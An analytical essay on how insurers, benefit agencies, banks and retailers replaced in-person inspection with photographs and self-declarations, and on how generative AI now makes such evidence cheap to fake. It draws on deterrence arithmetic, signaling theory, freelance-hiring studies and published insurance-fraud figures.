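# Remote claims, refunds and identity checks when evidence is cheap to fake

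## How photographs and self-declarations replaced inspection

An institution that pays out money or opens an account on request has to check that the request is true. An insurer needs to know that the car is dented, a benefit agency needs to know that the applicant has lost her job, a bank needs to know that the new customer is the man named in the passport, and a shop needs to know that the vase arrived in pieces. Somebody from the institution used to see the car or the person, and the shop took the vase back. Since about 1990 all four have moved towards remote evidence, meaning photographs, video, scans or statements that a claimant sends in without anyone from the institution seeing the person or the object. This made claims quicker and cheaper to handle, and claimants mostly like it. Generative AI, software that produces pictures, documents and text from a short written instruction, has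 since made such evidence very cheap to fabricate. Institutions now have to work out which facts they still know and which they have been taking on trust.

### Motor insurance

The best figures on this change come from car insurance. Until the mid-2010s, an American driver with a dented door had the damage priced by someone who inspected the car in person. An adjuster, the insurer's employee who examines a loss and puts a figure on it, came to the car, or an independent appraiser did. Otherwise the owner drove to an inspection station run by the insurer or to a repair shop under contract with it. With photo estimating, the owner takes pictures with a phone, usually through the insurer's app, and an adjuster at a desk writes the estimate from them.

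Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States, switched to photo inspection in 2017. Its app, QuickFoto Claim, was already a couple of years old when the company told Insurance Business that it expected to inspect the vast majority of drivable cars remotely by the summer, starting with Texas and California. By August, roughly half of drivable vehicles were going through the app, according to the company's president, Matt Winter, in the transcript of its call with investors, *ALL Q2 2017 Earnings Call* (2017). He said that getting a car inspected and an estimate written had taken five to seven days and now took hours. Claims Journal (2017) reported the new time as 24 hours. Barber (2019), an Allstate director presenting the company's automation work, later put it at 13 hours and reported about 8,000 photo estimates a week, up from 500 a year earlier, with nine in ten customers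 choosing to take the pictures themselves.

Most of the saving was driving time. Adjusters had spent much of the day driving between cars and body shops, and staff at two new "digital operating centers" now handled claims from the whole country at their desks. On the same call, the chief executive, Tom Wilson, spoke of severance for over 500 people and of 937 drive-in inspection sites, many on month-to-month leases because the company had expected the change. Allstate took a $52 million charge that quarter, though Wilson said part of it came from reorganising the legal department. Chicago Tribune's *Allstate Lays Off 500, Lets Customers Photograph Damage* (2017) attributed most of the lost jobs to photo claims.

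Figures published by Mitchell, which sells estimating software to insurers, give a rough idea of how much time adjusters save by not driving. *Field Inspection vs Virtual Estimating Trends* (Sun, 2018) gives three to four appraisals a day in the field and more than 15 to 20 from photographs. *Empower Your Customers and Appraisers with Photo-Based Estimating* (Mandell, 2019) gives four to five and 16. On Mandell's numbers, assuming an eight-hour day, a field estimate takes about an hour and a half to two hours and a desk estimate takes half an hour. Mitchell has an interest in showing a large gap, but an adjuster who no longer drives should manage several times as many estimates, and Allstate's closures suggest that the savings were real.

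Photographs were worse for pricing repairs. A photograph can show a damaged bumper but not the bent bracket behind it, so the repairer who takes the car apart often asks for more money, called a supplement. Sun reports that in Mitchell's data for 2013 to 2017, the average supplement to a photo estimate was more than half the original estimate. That percentage overstates the problem because insurers use photographs mostly for small jobs, where a few hundred dollars is a large share of the estimate. Mandell recommends photo estimates for drivable cars with minor damage, ideally under $3,000, when nobody is hurt and the car is unlikely to be written off. Winter told investors that supplements at Allstate had risen only slightly, and that the company was checking the quality of its photo estimates with second reviews and some visits in person.

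Those tests checked the size of the estimate, so an insurer can run them for years, find the prices about right, and still know little about how often the damage existed. The supplement provides a second look because a mechanic examines the car in person. But if the owner keeps the money and leaves the dent unrepaired, the photographs are the only inspection.

The rest of the industry followed. Autobody News' *Shops Writing Larger Percentage of Initial Estimates for Direct Repair Claims* (2024) reports that photo estimates grew from under 1% of claims in 2016 to 25.6% in the first nine months of 2024, according to CCC, whose software US insurers and repair shops use to process claims. The pandemic helped. CollisionWeek's *CCC Reports Accelerated Growth of Photo Estimate and AI-Supported Claims* (2020) reports that the share of claims going through CCC's own photo tool more than doubled between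 January and May 2020. Growth has since slowed considerably, with photographs making up 26.4% of inspections of repairable cars in 2025, according to CCC figures reported by Claims Journal. That is lower than the half Allstate reported in 2017, partly because it includes cars that had to be towed as well as drivable ones. It also leaves out write-offs, which CCC Intelligent Solutions' *CCC Crash Course 2026 Report Finds Higher Severity* (2026) puts at 23.1% of claims.

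The one-quarter share understates how far insurers have withdrawn from inspecting cars themselves. Their own staff wrote more than 40% of first estimates in 2017 but 18% in 2024, according to figures in Autobody News. Repair shops under contract with the insurer do the largest share of inspections, 46.7% in 2025, and although they handle the cars in person, they also get the repair work.

State law slowed the change in places. Massachusetts had banned photo estimating when Allstate began closing its drive-in stations, so the ones there stayed open. Virginia changed its law in 2016 to allow photo estimates. According to Autobody News' *Collision Repairers Actually Lament Lack of Insurance Adjusters in Shops*, a body-shop association secured a condition that an insurer must inspect the car physically if the repairer disagrees with the estimate. That condition protects repairers against low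 prices but has no effect on claims that never reach a repairer.

Home insurers have also moved partly away from inspecting damage in person. In 2017 Allstate was sending drones and other aircraft over storm-damaged houses, and its customers could already claim for minor damage to their belongings by photograph. On Barber's slides, a house inspection by live video took three days to complete, compared with six to eight for an adjuster's visit. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog on insurance disputes, describes an arrangement in which one person visits the house to take pictures and measurements, and a desk adjuster who never goes there decides what to pay. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Future of Claims 2021 Report* (2021) places the "touchless" claim at the far end of its scale. Software takes such a claim from report to payment, and no employee looks even at the photographs.

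### Unemployment benefits

Public benefits changed earlier, beginning with telephone claims rather than photographs. From the start of American unemployment insurance in 1935, most people who lost a job went to a local office to file a claim and certify that they were available for work and looking for it. Colorado began taking first claims by telephone in 1991, other states followed from 1995, and internet filing became widespread around 2000. Ebenstein and Stange (2010), in *Does Inconvenience Explain Low Take-Up?*, found that nearly all first claims were made in person in 1990 but only 13% were in 2006, when more than half came by phone and over 30% online. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *Better Data Needed to Assess Reemployment Services to Claimants* (2005) that claimants filing remotely had no face-to-face contact with staff when they filed.

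States moved unemployment claims to the telephone to cut costs and improve service. In one national survey, claimants estimated that filing took them 61 minutes in person and 11 by telephone. Nearly every state that introduced telephone filing then closed its local claims counters. In Massachusetts, the legislature forced the agency to keep some offices open, and the agency reopened 23, but only 11% of claimants chose to use one in 2003. Ebenstein and Stange found that the easier process made no appreciable difference to the number of eligible people who claimed benefits, and that its main effect was a smaller state payroll.

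Officials worried that a voice on the telephone would be easier to fake than a person at a counter. Needels, Corson and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluation of the Impact of Telephone Initial Claims Filing*, studied seven states for the US Department of Labor and detected no rise in overpayments. However, recorded overpayments that could be traced to the first claim were too rare to settle the question either way. Almost all the administrators they asked had noticed no change, but one had found it harder to check whether claimants really had dependants, since they no longer brought in the documents.

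That exception deserved more attention than it got in 2000. A state does not need to see the applicant when someone else supplies the decisive fact, as employers do for past wages. Claims about dependants had no such source, so the claimant's word or a copy of a document became the evidence. Later systems let applicants upload scans and photographs of papers they would once have handed over in person. During the pandemic, some programmes paid on self-certification, the applicant's own declaration without supporting documents.

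### Bank accounts

The law requires banks to identify their customers, under rules known as "know your customer" (KYC). In a branch, a clerk took the applicant's passport or driving licence, felt the paper or plastic, and compared the photograph with the applicant's face. When a bank opens accounts through an app, the applicant photographs the document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two, sometimes with an employee's help. Branches and clerks cost money, and a customer who has to travel to open an account may open one elsewhere.

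In car insurance, a mechanic can later find that the estimate was wrong, but account opening has no such check. If the software accepts a false face with a false licence, the bank opens an account for someone who does not exist, and may learn of it only when money goes missing.

### Refunds

Shops long required customers to bring goods back to get a refund. Online shopping made this expensive because the goods had to be shipped, and retailers began to drop the requirement. A returnless refund is a refund paid without the goods being sent back, often based on a photograph. *Inside 'returnless refunds,' where you can get your money back* (Hadero, 2024) gives the example of a $20 T-shirt that might cost $30 in shipping and handling to recover. The shop refunds the $20 whether or not it takes the shirt back, so requiring a return means spending $30 to recover a shirt it can resell for at most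 $20, which leaves it at least $10 worse off. If the shirt is torn and can't be resold, the shop loses the full $30.

A retailer should take back only items it can resell for more than the cost of processing the return. CBS News' *Retailers quietly tell customers they can keep unwanted items* lists those costs as shipping, warehouse work including inspection, and the time customer-service staff spend on calls about the refund. Together they averaged nearly 60% of the original price, so many returns are still worth accepting. But shipping costs depend on size and weight, so cheap, bulky items are the first that aren't worth taking back. Amazon told one customer in Los Angeles to keep 25 pounds of dog food and refunded him $22.68.

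Warehouse space is also a constraint. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) reports that retailers expected customers to return 19.3% of online sales, and that 40% of retailers had prioritized outgoing orders over processing returns at some point in the past year because they lacked the warehouse capacity for both. In the same report, 76% of shoppers preferred a return option with an instant refund or exchange.

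Amazon gave its outside sellers the option of returnless refunds in 2017, and more retailers took up the practice during the pandemic, according to RetailWire's *Retailers give customers refunds and tell them to keep items* (2021). NDWorks' *‘Returnless returns’ boost brands among consumers* reports that by 2023, 59% of more than 500 retail executives surveyed said they used it, up from 26% the year before. Those percentages include any company that uses the practice, however rarely. Amazon says it applies to a "very small number" of items, and CBS News' *Returns are so costly for retailers* reports that 27% of the companies that offer it named goods of up to $20 as eligible. But in 2024 Amazon extended the option to purchases under $75 from sellers who use its US warehouses, and Hadero describes a customer who kept a $300 desk that had arrived with pieces missing.

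Retailers ask for a photograph when a shopper says a shirt arrived torn, but need no evidence if she merely dislikes it. According to Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*, a customer-service employee may look at the picture, read her account, check the delivery record and approve the refund. Many retailers also use software that weighs the customer's past purchases and returns against shipping costs and demand for the item, and they don't publicize the rules for fear that people will game them. They now infer from the customer's history some of what they used to learn by inspecting the parcel, which works better for long-standing customers than for new ones.

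### What a visit established in passing

When an adjuster went out to price the damage to a car, she also confirmed several other facts. She could read the identification number stamped on the body, so she knew which car it was. She could see the dent on that car from any side and touch it. Because she was there on a particular day at a particular address, she knew that the damage existed by that day and that the car was where the owner said. These checks took no extra time, and nobody thought of them as fraud checks.

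Benefit claims, refunds and identity checks also relied on people or objects being physically present. Someone claiming unemployment benefit under forty names had to go to the counter forty times and risk a clerk recognizing him. A shop that took back a broken vase could see that it was broken and knew the shopper could no longer use or sell it. A bank clerk saw the customer and the identity document together.

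An adjuster's visit established which object was damaged, where it was and the latest date the damage could have happened, but the adjuster had to judge the cause. Only rust or dirt might show that a dent was a year old, and an owner could make a fresh one with a hammer. Clerks who inspected documents also let good forgeries through.

A photograph can show that a car door is dented, but whose door it is, where it was and when the dent appeared all come from the claimant's account. The number plate may be in the frame, and the phone usually records the date and time in the file, often with the location, but anyone with ordinary software can alter all of these. The claimant also chooses the angle and which pictures to send.

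### Generated, edited and reused evidence

False photographs can be produced in several ways, which pose different problems for a checker. The oldest method, reusing evidence, needs no software. It means presenting a real photograph or document as showing a different event, date, object or person. For example, a driver whose car is undamaged might find a picture of the same model with a crushed wing in a salvage listing and submit it as a picture of his own car.

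Generated evidence is remote evidence made wholly or partly by an AI model. In the simplest case, the whole image is generated. A shopper whose vase arrived intact asks an AI model for a picture of broken glass on a kitchen floor and sends it to the shop. Practical Ecommerce published a generated image of a shattered vase and noted that a ten-word prompt was enough to make it.

An edited photograph starts from a real one. For example, a car owner photographs his undamaged bumper, on his own drive with his number plate showing, and has an AI tool add a crack. This also counts as generated evidence, because a model made part of the picture. If he painted in the same crack by hand, the photograph would be edited but not generated. People with enough skill and patience could do that long before image models existed.

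Software that looks for traces of AI will find none in the salvage picture, because it is a real photograph of a car. A search for earlier copies may turn up the salvage listing, but it won't help with the invented vase, which has no earlier copy. The cracked bumper may be the hardest of these to catch, because only the crack is false, and the plate, the car and the drive all match the insurer's records.

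## What a piece of evidence proves once it is cheap to fake

A shop that asks for a photograph of a broken vase is relying on the photograph being harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. A customer whose vase broke in the post can take the picture in a minute. A customer whose vase arrived whole used to have to break it, find someone else's picture that matched, or forge one with editing software. That effort deterred some false claims, so a claim with a photograph was more likely to be true than one without.

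A photograph is evidence of breakage only to the extent that liars find it harder to produce than honest customers do. Suppose 1,000 customers want a refund for breakage and 50 of them are lying. If every honest customer can supply a photograph but only ten of the liars can, the shop receives 960 photographs and about 1% of them are false. If an image model lets all 50 liars supply one, 5% are false, the same share as if the shop had never asked for photographs.

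*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to recordings of unknown origin. A viewer with only a weak detector should be 97% confident that a recording is real when one in ten is synthetic, and 88% confident when three in ten are. That calculation takes the share of fakes as given, but the book acknowledges that people choose how many to make. An institution therefore needs to know when people would find it worthwhile to send a fake.

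### When a fake pays

Let V be the payout, c what it costs the claimant to make the fake, p the chance that the institution catches it, and F the penalty if it does. The claimant spends c whatever happens. He receives V with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so his average gain is (1 − p)V − pF − c. The fake pays when that is above zero:

(1 − p)V > c + pF

Solving for p gives the catch rate at which faking stops being worthwhile:

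p = (V − c) / (V + F)

If a refund is £150, the penalty for a fake claim is £50 and the fake costs £60 to make, the shop needs to catch (150 − 60) / (150 + 50), or 45%, of fakes to deter people. If the cost of the fake falls to nothing, it needs to catch 75%. A check that used to be a deterrent may therefore stop working even if the shop's staff, software and rules are as good as they were last year.

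The cost c includes the discomfort of lying as well as time and money. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), a theoretical paper on tests that people can cheat, counts this psychological cost among the costs of falsifying. It probably matters a good deal in insurance. According to the review *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*, most research finds that opportunistic "soft" fraud is more common than planned criminal fraud, and that consumers' ethics are an important part of the problem. An image model makes forgery less work but doesn't remove the discomfort of lying, so c will stay well above zero for many people. Surveys that ask people whether they would edit a claim photograph give some idea of how many.

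But a check has to deter the people with the lowest c, so the average is a poor guide. If nine customers in ten would never send a false picture and the tenth has no qualms, the shop still needs the 75% rate to deter the tenth. Organised fraudsters are even harder to deter, because they can spread the cost of a good method over hundreds of claims.

F is the claimant's average loss each time he is caught, not counting the payout he failed to get. If a shop closes cheats' accounts, which are worth £500 to their owners, but does so after only one refused fake in ten, F is £50. If refusal means only a polite email, F is zero, and when c is also zero the formula gives V / V, or 100%. Only certain detection deters a claimant who loses nothing by trying, because even a 1% chance of £150 is better than no chance.

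The catch rate p covers the whole process, including any phone call, records check or visit, not just the software that examines the file. It measures only the share of fakes caught, so a process with a high p may still refuse many honest people. Deterrence depends on what claimants believe p to be, so a shop that catches 80% of fakes will still receive plenty if its customers think it catches 20%. The formula also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Someone who dreads being caught will stop at a lower p, so the formula predicts the direction of changes in behaviour better than their size.

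### Free retries

A claimant whose picture is rejected can often send another. Shops ask for clearer photographs and identity apps let applicants retake a selfie, because honest people sometimes send blurred pictures.

If a check catches 90% of fakes and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all of ten fakes is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 65%, and it rises to about 90% after 22 attempts. Even a check that catches 99% of fakes lets at least one of ten through about 10% of the time.

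Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate a claimant's chance of success. If the software recognises a trace that one image model leaves in all its pictures, ten pictures from that model will probably all fail. But the claimant can switch to another model or change the picture after each refusal. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) stresses that cheap generation lets attackers keep adjusting until the output looks right to its audience. A claimant with his own copy of the detector can test pictures privately and submit only one that passes, so a limit on attempts won't stop him.

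Retries are much less dangerous when each one costs something. Suppose a check catches a fake with probability p, each fake costs c to make, and each failure brings a penalty F. A cheat who keeps trying until he succeeds makes 1 / (1 − p) attempts on average and spends (c + pF) / (1 − p) in total. This is less than the payout V exactly when a single attempt would be profitable on average. With a 90% catch rate and a £50 penalty, he fails nine times on average and loses £450 to gain £150. An institution that can't impose a penalty can cap the number of attempts. At a 90% catch rate, a cheat gets through 19% of the time with two attempts and 65% of the time with ten. The cap turns away some honest people with bad cameras, and it is useless if a cheat can start again with a new account.

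### Why small payouts are newly exposed

If forging a convincing picture takes £60 worth of effort, nobody will do it for a £50 refund, so the shop can pay such claims without checking. The table shows the catch rate needed to deter forgery at several payouts, with a fixed £50 penalty.

| Payout | Rate needed when a fake costs £60 | Rate needed when a fake is free |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | none | 50% |
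| £150 | 45% | 75% |
| £1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| £5,000 | 98% | 99% |

Large payouts were always worth forging for, so their protection had to come from visits, invoices and investigators. For payouts above the old cost of forging, the detection rate needed rises by c / (V + F), which shrinks as the payout grows. The rise is largest when the payout equals the old cost of £60, where the shop goes from needing no check to needing one that catches 55% of fakes. Realistically, larger frauds would carry larger penalties, which would lower the rates at the bottom of the table and make the change there even smaller.

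How much easier evidence has become to fake depends on what the institution asks for. Pictures of cracked phone screens have been easy to find online for years, so a retailer that accepts any such picture was already exposed. The change is greatest where the evidence has to match a particular object, such as the bumper of a car whose number plate the insurer has on file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how the risk of fakes now extends beyond photographs to invoices, receipts, contracts and screenshots, because image models can put plausible institutional wording into a plausible layout.

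Small payouts are also the ones least worth checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) is mainly about scholarship and creative work, but its condition for checking also fits claims. The reliability of the check multiplied by the stake has to exceed the cost of checking one item. For a refund, the stake is the payout multiplied by the chance that the claim is false. If one £30 claim in twenty is false and a check catches 90% of the false ones, it saves an average of £1.35 per claim. That covers a little over five minutes of work by an employee who costs £15 an hour.

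This leaves out the fakes that people never send because they expect a check. Deterrence is hard to keep up, however, because a check that deters nearly all cheats will catch almost none, which gives managers a reason to stop paying staff to do it. Picard's *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (1996) modelled insurers and dishonest policyholders and found that the outcome depends on whether insurers can credibly commit to their audits.

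Software makes checks cheaper. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard false news articles are to verify, puts the cost of generating one with a cheap model at about 0.1 cents and the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it at over 20 cents. Although the check costs more than a hundred times as much as the fake, 20 cents is very little to spend on a £150 refund. But the agent works by searching the web, and there is nothing on the web about what happened to one customer's vase. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu add that checking AI with AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can have the same blind spots. They expect the cost of verification to stay tied to human time while the cost of producing things falls with the price of computing.

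### Signals, audits and forgery in economic theory

Economists had worked out most of this logic before image models existed. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive she will be. Education helps them identify productive applicants if those applicants need less money and effort to get it. His later essay *Signaling, Screening, and Information* illustrates this with two groups who pay different amounts for each year of study. Suppose a year costs one group £10,000 and the other £5,000, and a four-year degree raises lifetime pay by £30,000. Only the second group enrols, so employers can identify its members by their degrees even if the course taught them nothing. If an invention cuts the cost to £1,000 a year for everybody, both groups enrol and employers can no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

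In Spence's model, applicants bear a cost to be believed. Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* instead considers paying to check a claim. Only one party sees the loss, and verifying it costs money. Without verification, the payment has to be a fixed amount, because the person who suffered the loss would otherwise always report whichever figure paid best. In an insurance policy that amount is zero, so small losses go uninsured, and verification happens only when the loss is large enough to justify the expense. This is one explanation of the deductible, the first part of a loss that policyholders bear themselves.

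Townsend assumed that a paid-for check is always right. Photographs seemed almost that reliable and cost almost nothing, which made small claims worth paying. If photographs stop verifying anything, his reasoning implies that an institution must either use a more expensive check or make a payment that doesn't depend on the claimant's story. He also found that random checks can work better than a fixed rule. The deterrence formula gives a rough idea of the penalty they require. If faking a £150 loss costs nothing and inspectors check one claim in ten without error, the penalty has to be at least £1,350. A shop can't fine its customers that much, though an insurer may come close by cancelling a policy.

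Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, dropped the assumption of a reliable check and let the insured person distort the evidence at a cost. Among contracts that give nobody a reason to falsify, the best one typically pays a flat amount over one range of outcomes and changes less than one for one over the rest. For example, if faking each extra £1 of damage costs 20p, a policy that pays more than 20p for each extra £1 makes padding a claim profitable. As the cost of faking falls to zero, the payment has to stop responding to the damage to keep padding unprofitable. Insurers pay far more than 20p in the pound, so they must be relying on detection, penalties and conscience. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may tolerate some falsification, since removing every temptation can reduce coverage by more than it is worth. Picard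 (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, treats costly verification and costly falsification as the two main approaches to the subject.

Perez-Richet and Skreta ask how to design a test when people can falsify what goes into it. Their example is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have fitted devices that make a car run cleaner while the regulator is measuring it. They assume that larger falsifications cost more. The regulator's best response is to set the pass mark stricter than the standard it wants cars to meet. The maker of a car that just meets that standard then falsifies the test slightly to pass, while a car that is slightly too dirty would need a large and expensive falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the first case productive falsification, because it gets acceptable cars approved.

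A customer whose vase did break may have lost the receipt and used a model to generate a new one. Her claim is true even though the receipt is fake, so a shop that treats every generated document as proof of fraud will refuse her along with customers whose claims are false.

The remedy works less well as falsifying gets cheaper. When falsifying is moderately expensive, the regulator has to approve some dirty cars openly so that their makers gain nothing by cheating. When it is cheap, the regulator must also reject some clean cars. If it is free, the regulator learns nothing useful without technology that detects falsification. Retailers already do something like approving dirty cars when they refund cheap items that a shopper merely dislikes without asking for evidence, so the shopper has no need to fake damage.

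### What recent models add

Research on AI and evidence since 2025 has mostly concerned jobs and scholarship. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the work of writing a plausible scientific paper used to act as a rough filter, and that reviewers lost it when writing became easy but checking stayed hard. Insurers and shops had a similar filter because forging evidence took effort.

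*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a market in which workers know their own ability, employers see only the work they submit, and anyone can buy AI output that looks the same as their own. Submitted work can still separate strong workers from weak ones, but weak workers' purchases raise the amount that strong workers must submit to stand apart. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers end up working harder than before. As the price of AI approaches zero, effort collapses and standing apart is no longer worthwhile. If workers can also sell output on the side and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on their effort.

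In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) gives applicants a second way to prove themselves, such as a supervised work trial, and assumes that strong applicants have a bigger advantage there than in written work. Even with this option, easier imitation raises the amount that strong applicants must produce. For claims, this suggests that asking for more pictures, more angles and a video puts extra work on honest people and may stop few cheats. An inspector's visit is closer to the supervised trial, because an honest owner can show a real dent with no extra effort, while an inspector would find no dent if it had only been edited into a photo.

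Vaccari's most surprising result is that more capacity for trials can leave employers knowing less, because a monopoly seller of AI help responds by targeting weaker applicants instead of strong ones. That is unlikely to matter for refunds, since the makers of general image models don't set their prices with one shop's checks in mind. Neither paper includes a penalty for using AI (F = 0), and both assume that the employer can't tell who used it. These conditions are harsher than the ones most insurers face.

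### What happened to cover letters

The best measurement of a signal losing its value comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025). The paper covers about 61,000 coding jobs on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications that workers sent for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job advertised. The scoring gave extra weight to signs that the worker had read the advertisement, and no weight to tailoring in a proposal copied almost word for word from the worker's earlier ones. The platform also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the advertisement.

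Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical step up from the average) improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same step was worth $14.85. A three-point increase in the score raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40% before the platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and by about 10% afterward.

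Employers had good reason to lose interest in tailored proposals. In the earlier period, better-tailored proposals predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but later they didn't. Workers who spent more time on an application still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Proposals had been informative in the earlier period even though the average worker spent only about a minute and a half on each application.

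The evidence has weak points. Ratings exist only for workers who were hired, and the later sample has 1,659 ratings, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one. The market was also changing in other ways, as the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Still, scores rose sharply when the platform's tool arrived, even when Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's scores over time. The study's most quoted result is that the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Those shifts come from a simulation in which writing takes no effort and employers have no written signal, and nobody has observed them in actual hiring.

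Other work on applications has similar findings, with a qualification. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the same platform and found that access to the writing tool improved workers' letters, especially those of weaker writers, and brought more callbacks. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models improve weaker applicants' letters most, but that these applicants don't get more interviews and letters become less informative. Bo Cowgill, discussing his forthcoming *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that generative AI can sometimes reveal skill more clearly. That could happen if people who are good at a job are also better at using the tools. This doesn't carry over to claims, because there is no reason to think that people with real dents are better at prompting an image model.

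As with freelance proposals, evidence for claims becomes less informative when it is easy to fake, but to a lesser extent. A proposal was informative almost entirely because it took effort, so employers could learn almost nothing from it once it took little. A photograph can keep some value if someone checks it against other facts, such as the car's colour and plate, the date of the storm or the weight of the parcel. Using AI to write a cover letter is not a crime, but sending a false photograph is a lie for which the claimant may lose their policy or account, so conscience and penalties should slow the decline.

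Insurers and shops are worse off than employers in other ways. An employer who stops trusting proposals can rely on price and past ratings and choose somebody else. An insurer decides each claim separately and owes the money if the claim is true, so it can't respond to doubtful photographs by paying everyone a little less. Employers on Freelancer.com could also learn from the finished work that a good proposal no longer meant a good worker, but an insurer gets no such feedback on a dent that nobody repairs. To find out whether photographs were still reliable, it would have to send inspectors to a random sample of the cars whose claims it had approved from photographs and count how many had the damage shown.

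## How much generated evidence is found in insurance claims and refunds

No insurer or retailer has published the results of inspecting its claims for generated evidence. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), an audit of fraud reporting in 18 countries, found no dataset from any insurer, regulator, trade association or researcher that measures what share of claim photographs are generated or edited. VentaVid sells tools for capturing and verifying digital evidence, so it has little reason to understate the problem. Insurers and retailers have published individual cases, annual totals for all fraud, and opinion surveys. Several percentages also circulate, but none seems to be based on a measurement.

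### Detected fraud in insurance

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) publishes the best-known annual total of detected insurance fraud. According to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, ABI members detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, 2.7% fewer than in 2024, but their value rose 14% to £1.34 billion. A claim counts if it was more likely than not fraudulent and the insurer acted on that, for example by refusing it or stopping a payment. The value is the amount claimants asked for, so refusing a £30,000 claim that the insurer would otherwise have settled for £10,000 adds £30,000 to the total.

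The ABI doesn't break this total down by the kind of evidence claimants sent. The average detected claim was worth £14,300, so the total mostly reflects large frauds. Catching another 10,000 people who used generated pictures to claim £500 each would have raised the total value by £5 million, or less than 0.4%, but the number of cases by about a tenth.

Detected travel insurance frauds rose 85% to 4,500, while their value rose only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell from roughly £3,000 to £1,900. Travellers often support small claims with receipts and photographs, so easily made fakes should appear in these claims first. But the ABI gives no cause for the rise, and insurers would report the same pattern if they had only started checking more small travel claims.

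The ABI revises these totals, so small changes in them mean little. ABI figures published in November 2025 put the 2024 total at 98,400 claims, but the 2.7% fall reported a year later implies about 96,500. The ABI raised its 2023 count from 84,400 (Garlick, 2025, *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud*) to 88,100. These revisions are about as large as the fall in 2025.

Individual insurers describe generated evidence but don't count it. Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but these figures can't be compared with earlier ones because they are the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July. Aviva says claims supported by generated images and manipulated documents are increasing, particularly in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many there were. It also reports growth in areas such as inflated repair bills, car hire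 and injury claims, which don't require fake images.

Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* reports a larger rise in detected fraud, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025, or 71%. Admiral attributes this to both more exaggeration by customers and its own better detection, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Better detection could account for the whole rise. For example, if Admiral caught 35% of fraud by value in 2024 and 60% in 2025, the detected total would rise by 71% even if customers committed the same amount of fraud in both years.

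Admiral also lists five recent cases of altered or misused pictures. One customer used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Two others used Photoshop to add damage, one to a pair of shoes and the other to the back of a car. Someone changed the number plate on a picture of a damaged car to claim for it twice, and someone else sent photographs of broken luggage that they had found online. Only the watch picture is clearly generated evidence, and the luggage photographs needed no editing. Admiral calls many of the images it receives amateurish.

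Other insurers' totals are also hard to compare. Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, gives 4,359 cases over 12 months, an average of about £25,000 each, which is twice Aviva's average. The two insurers sell different mixes of cover, and Aviva counts claims it suspects are fraudulent.

National figures differ even more. According to VentaVid, Italy's insurance regulator reported that 24.4% of motor liability claims in 2024 carried at least one indicator of fraud risk, while Dutch insurers proved fraud in about one claim in 1,042 in 2022. The Italian figure counts claims a screening rule picked out, and the Dutch one counts completed investigations. Any future figure for generated evidence will have the same ambiguity, because an insurer could report every picture its software flagged or only those an investigator confirmed. The two numbers might differ a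 hundredfold.

### Cases from other countries

Some published cases involve generated images. A Norwegian insurer received a generated picture of glasses with three arms, Belgian insurers found a generated picture of water damage with an extra window in the room, and the German insurers' association described generated X-rays sent to a pet insurer. Other cases used older methods. Zurich's head of claims fraud in Britain described people copying pictures of written-off cars from salvage websites and changing the number plates, and Allianz published a case in which a photograph of a van was copied from social media and submitted with an invoice for over £1,000.

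In 2022, before generated images were common, 5% of the claims that Swedish insurers rejected involved manipulated attachments, such as receipts or photographs with the date and place changed. If insurers rejected one claim in 50, for example, that would be one in 1,000 of all claims. Repeating the count now would show whether image models have increased manipulation or only replaced older methods.

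### What surveys measure

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) is the most detailed survey on the subject. Verisk, which sells data and fraud-detection services to insurers, commissioned two US polls between December 2025 and January 2026. One surveyed 1,000 adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, and the other surveyed 300 insurance claims professionals at manager level or above.

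Ninety-nine percent of the professionals had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. This figure doesn't measure how common such documents are, because a manager who has seen one doctored receipt in a career and a manager who sees ten a week both answer yes. Even if each professional's company received only one fake among 100,000 claims a year, about 99% of them could still answer yes.

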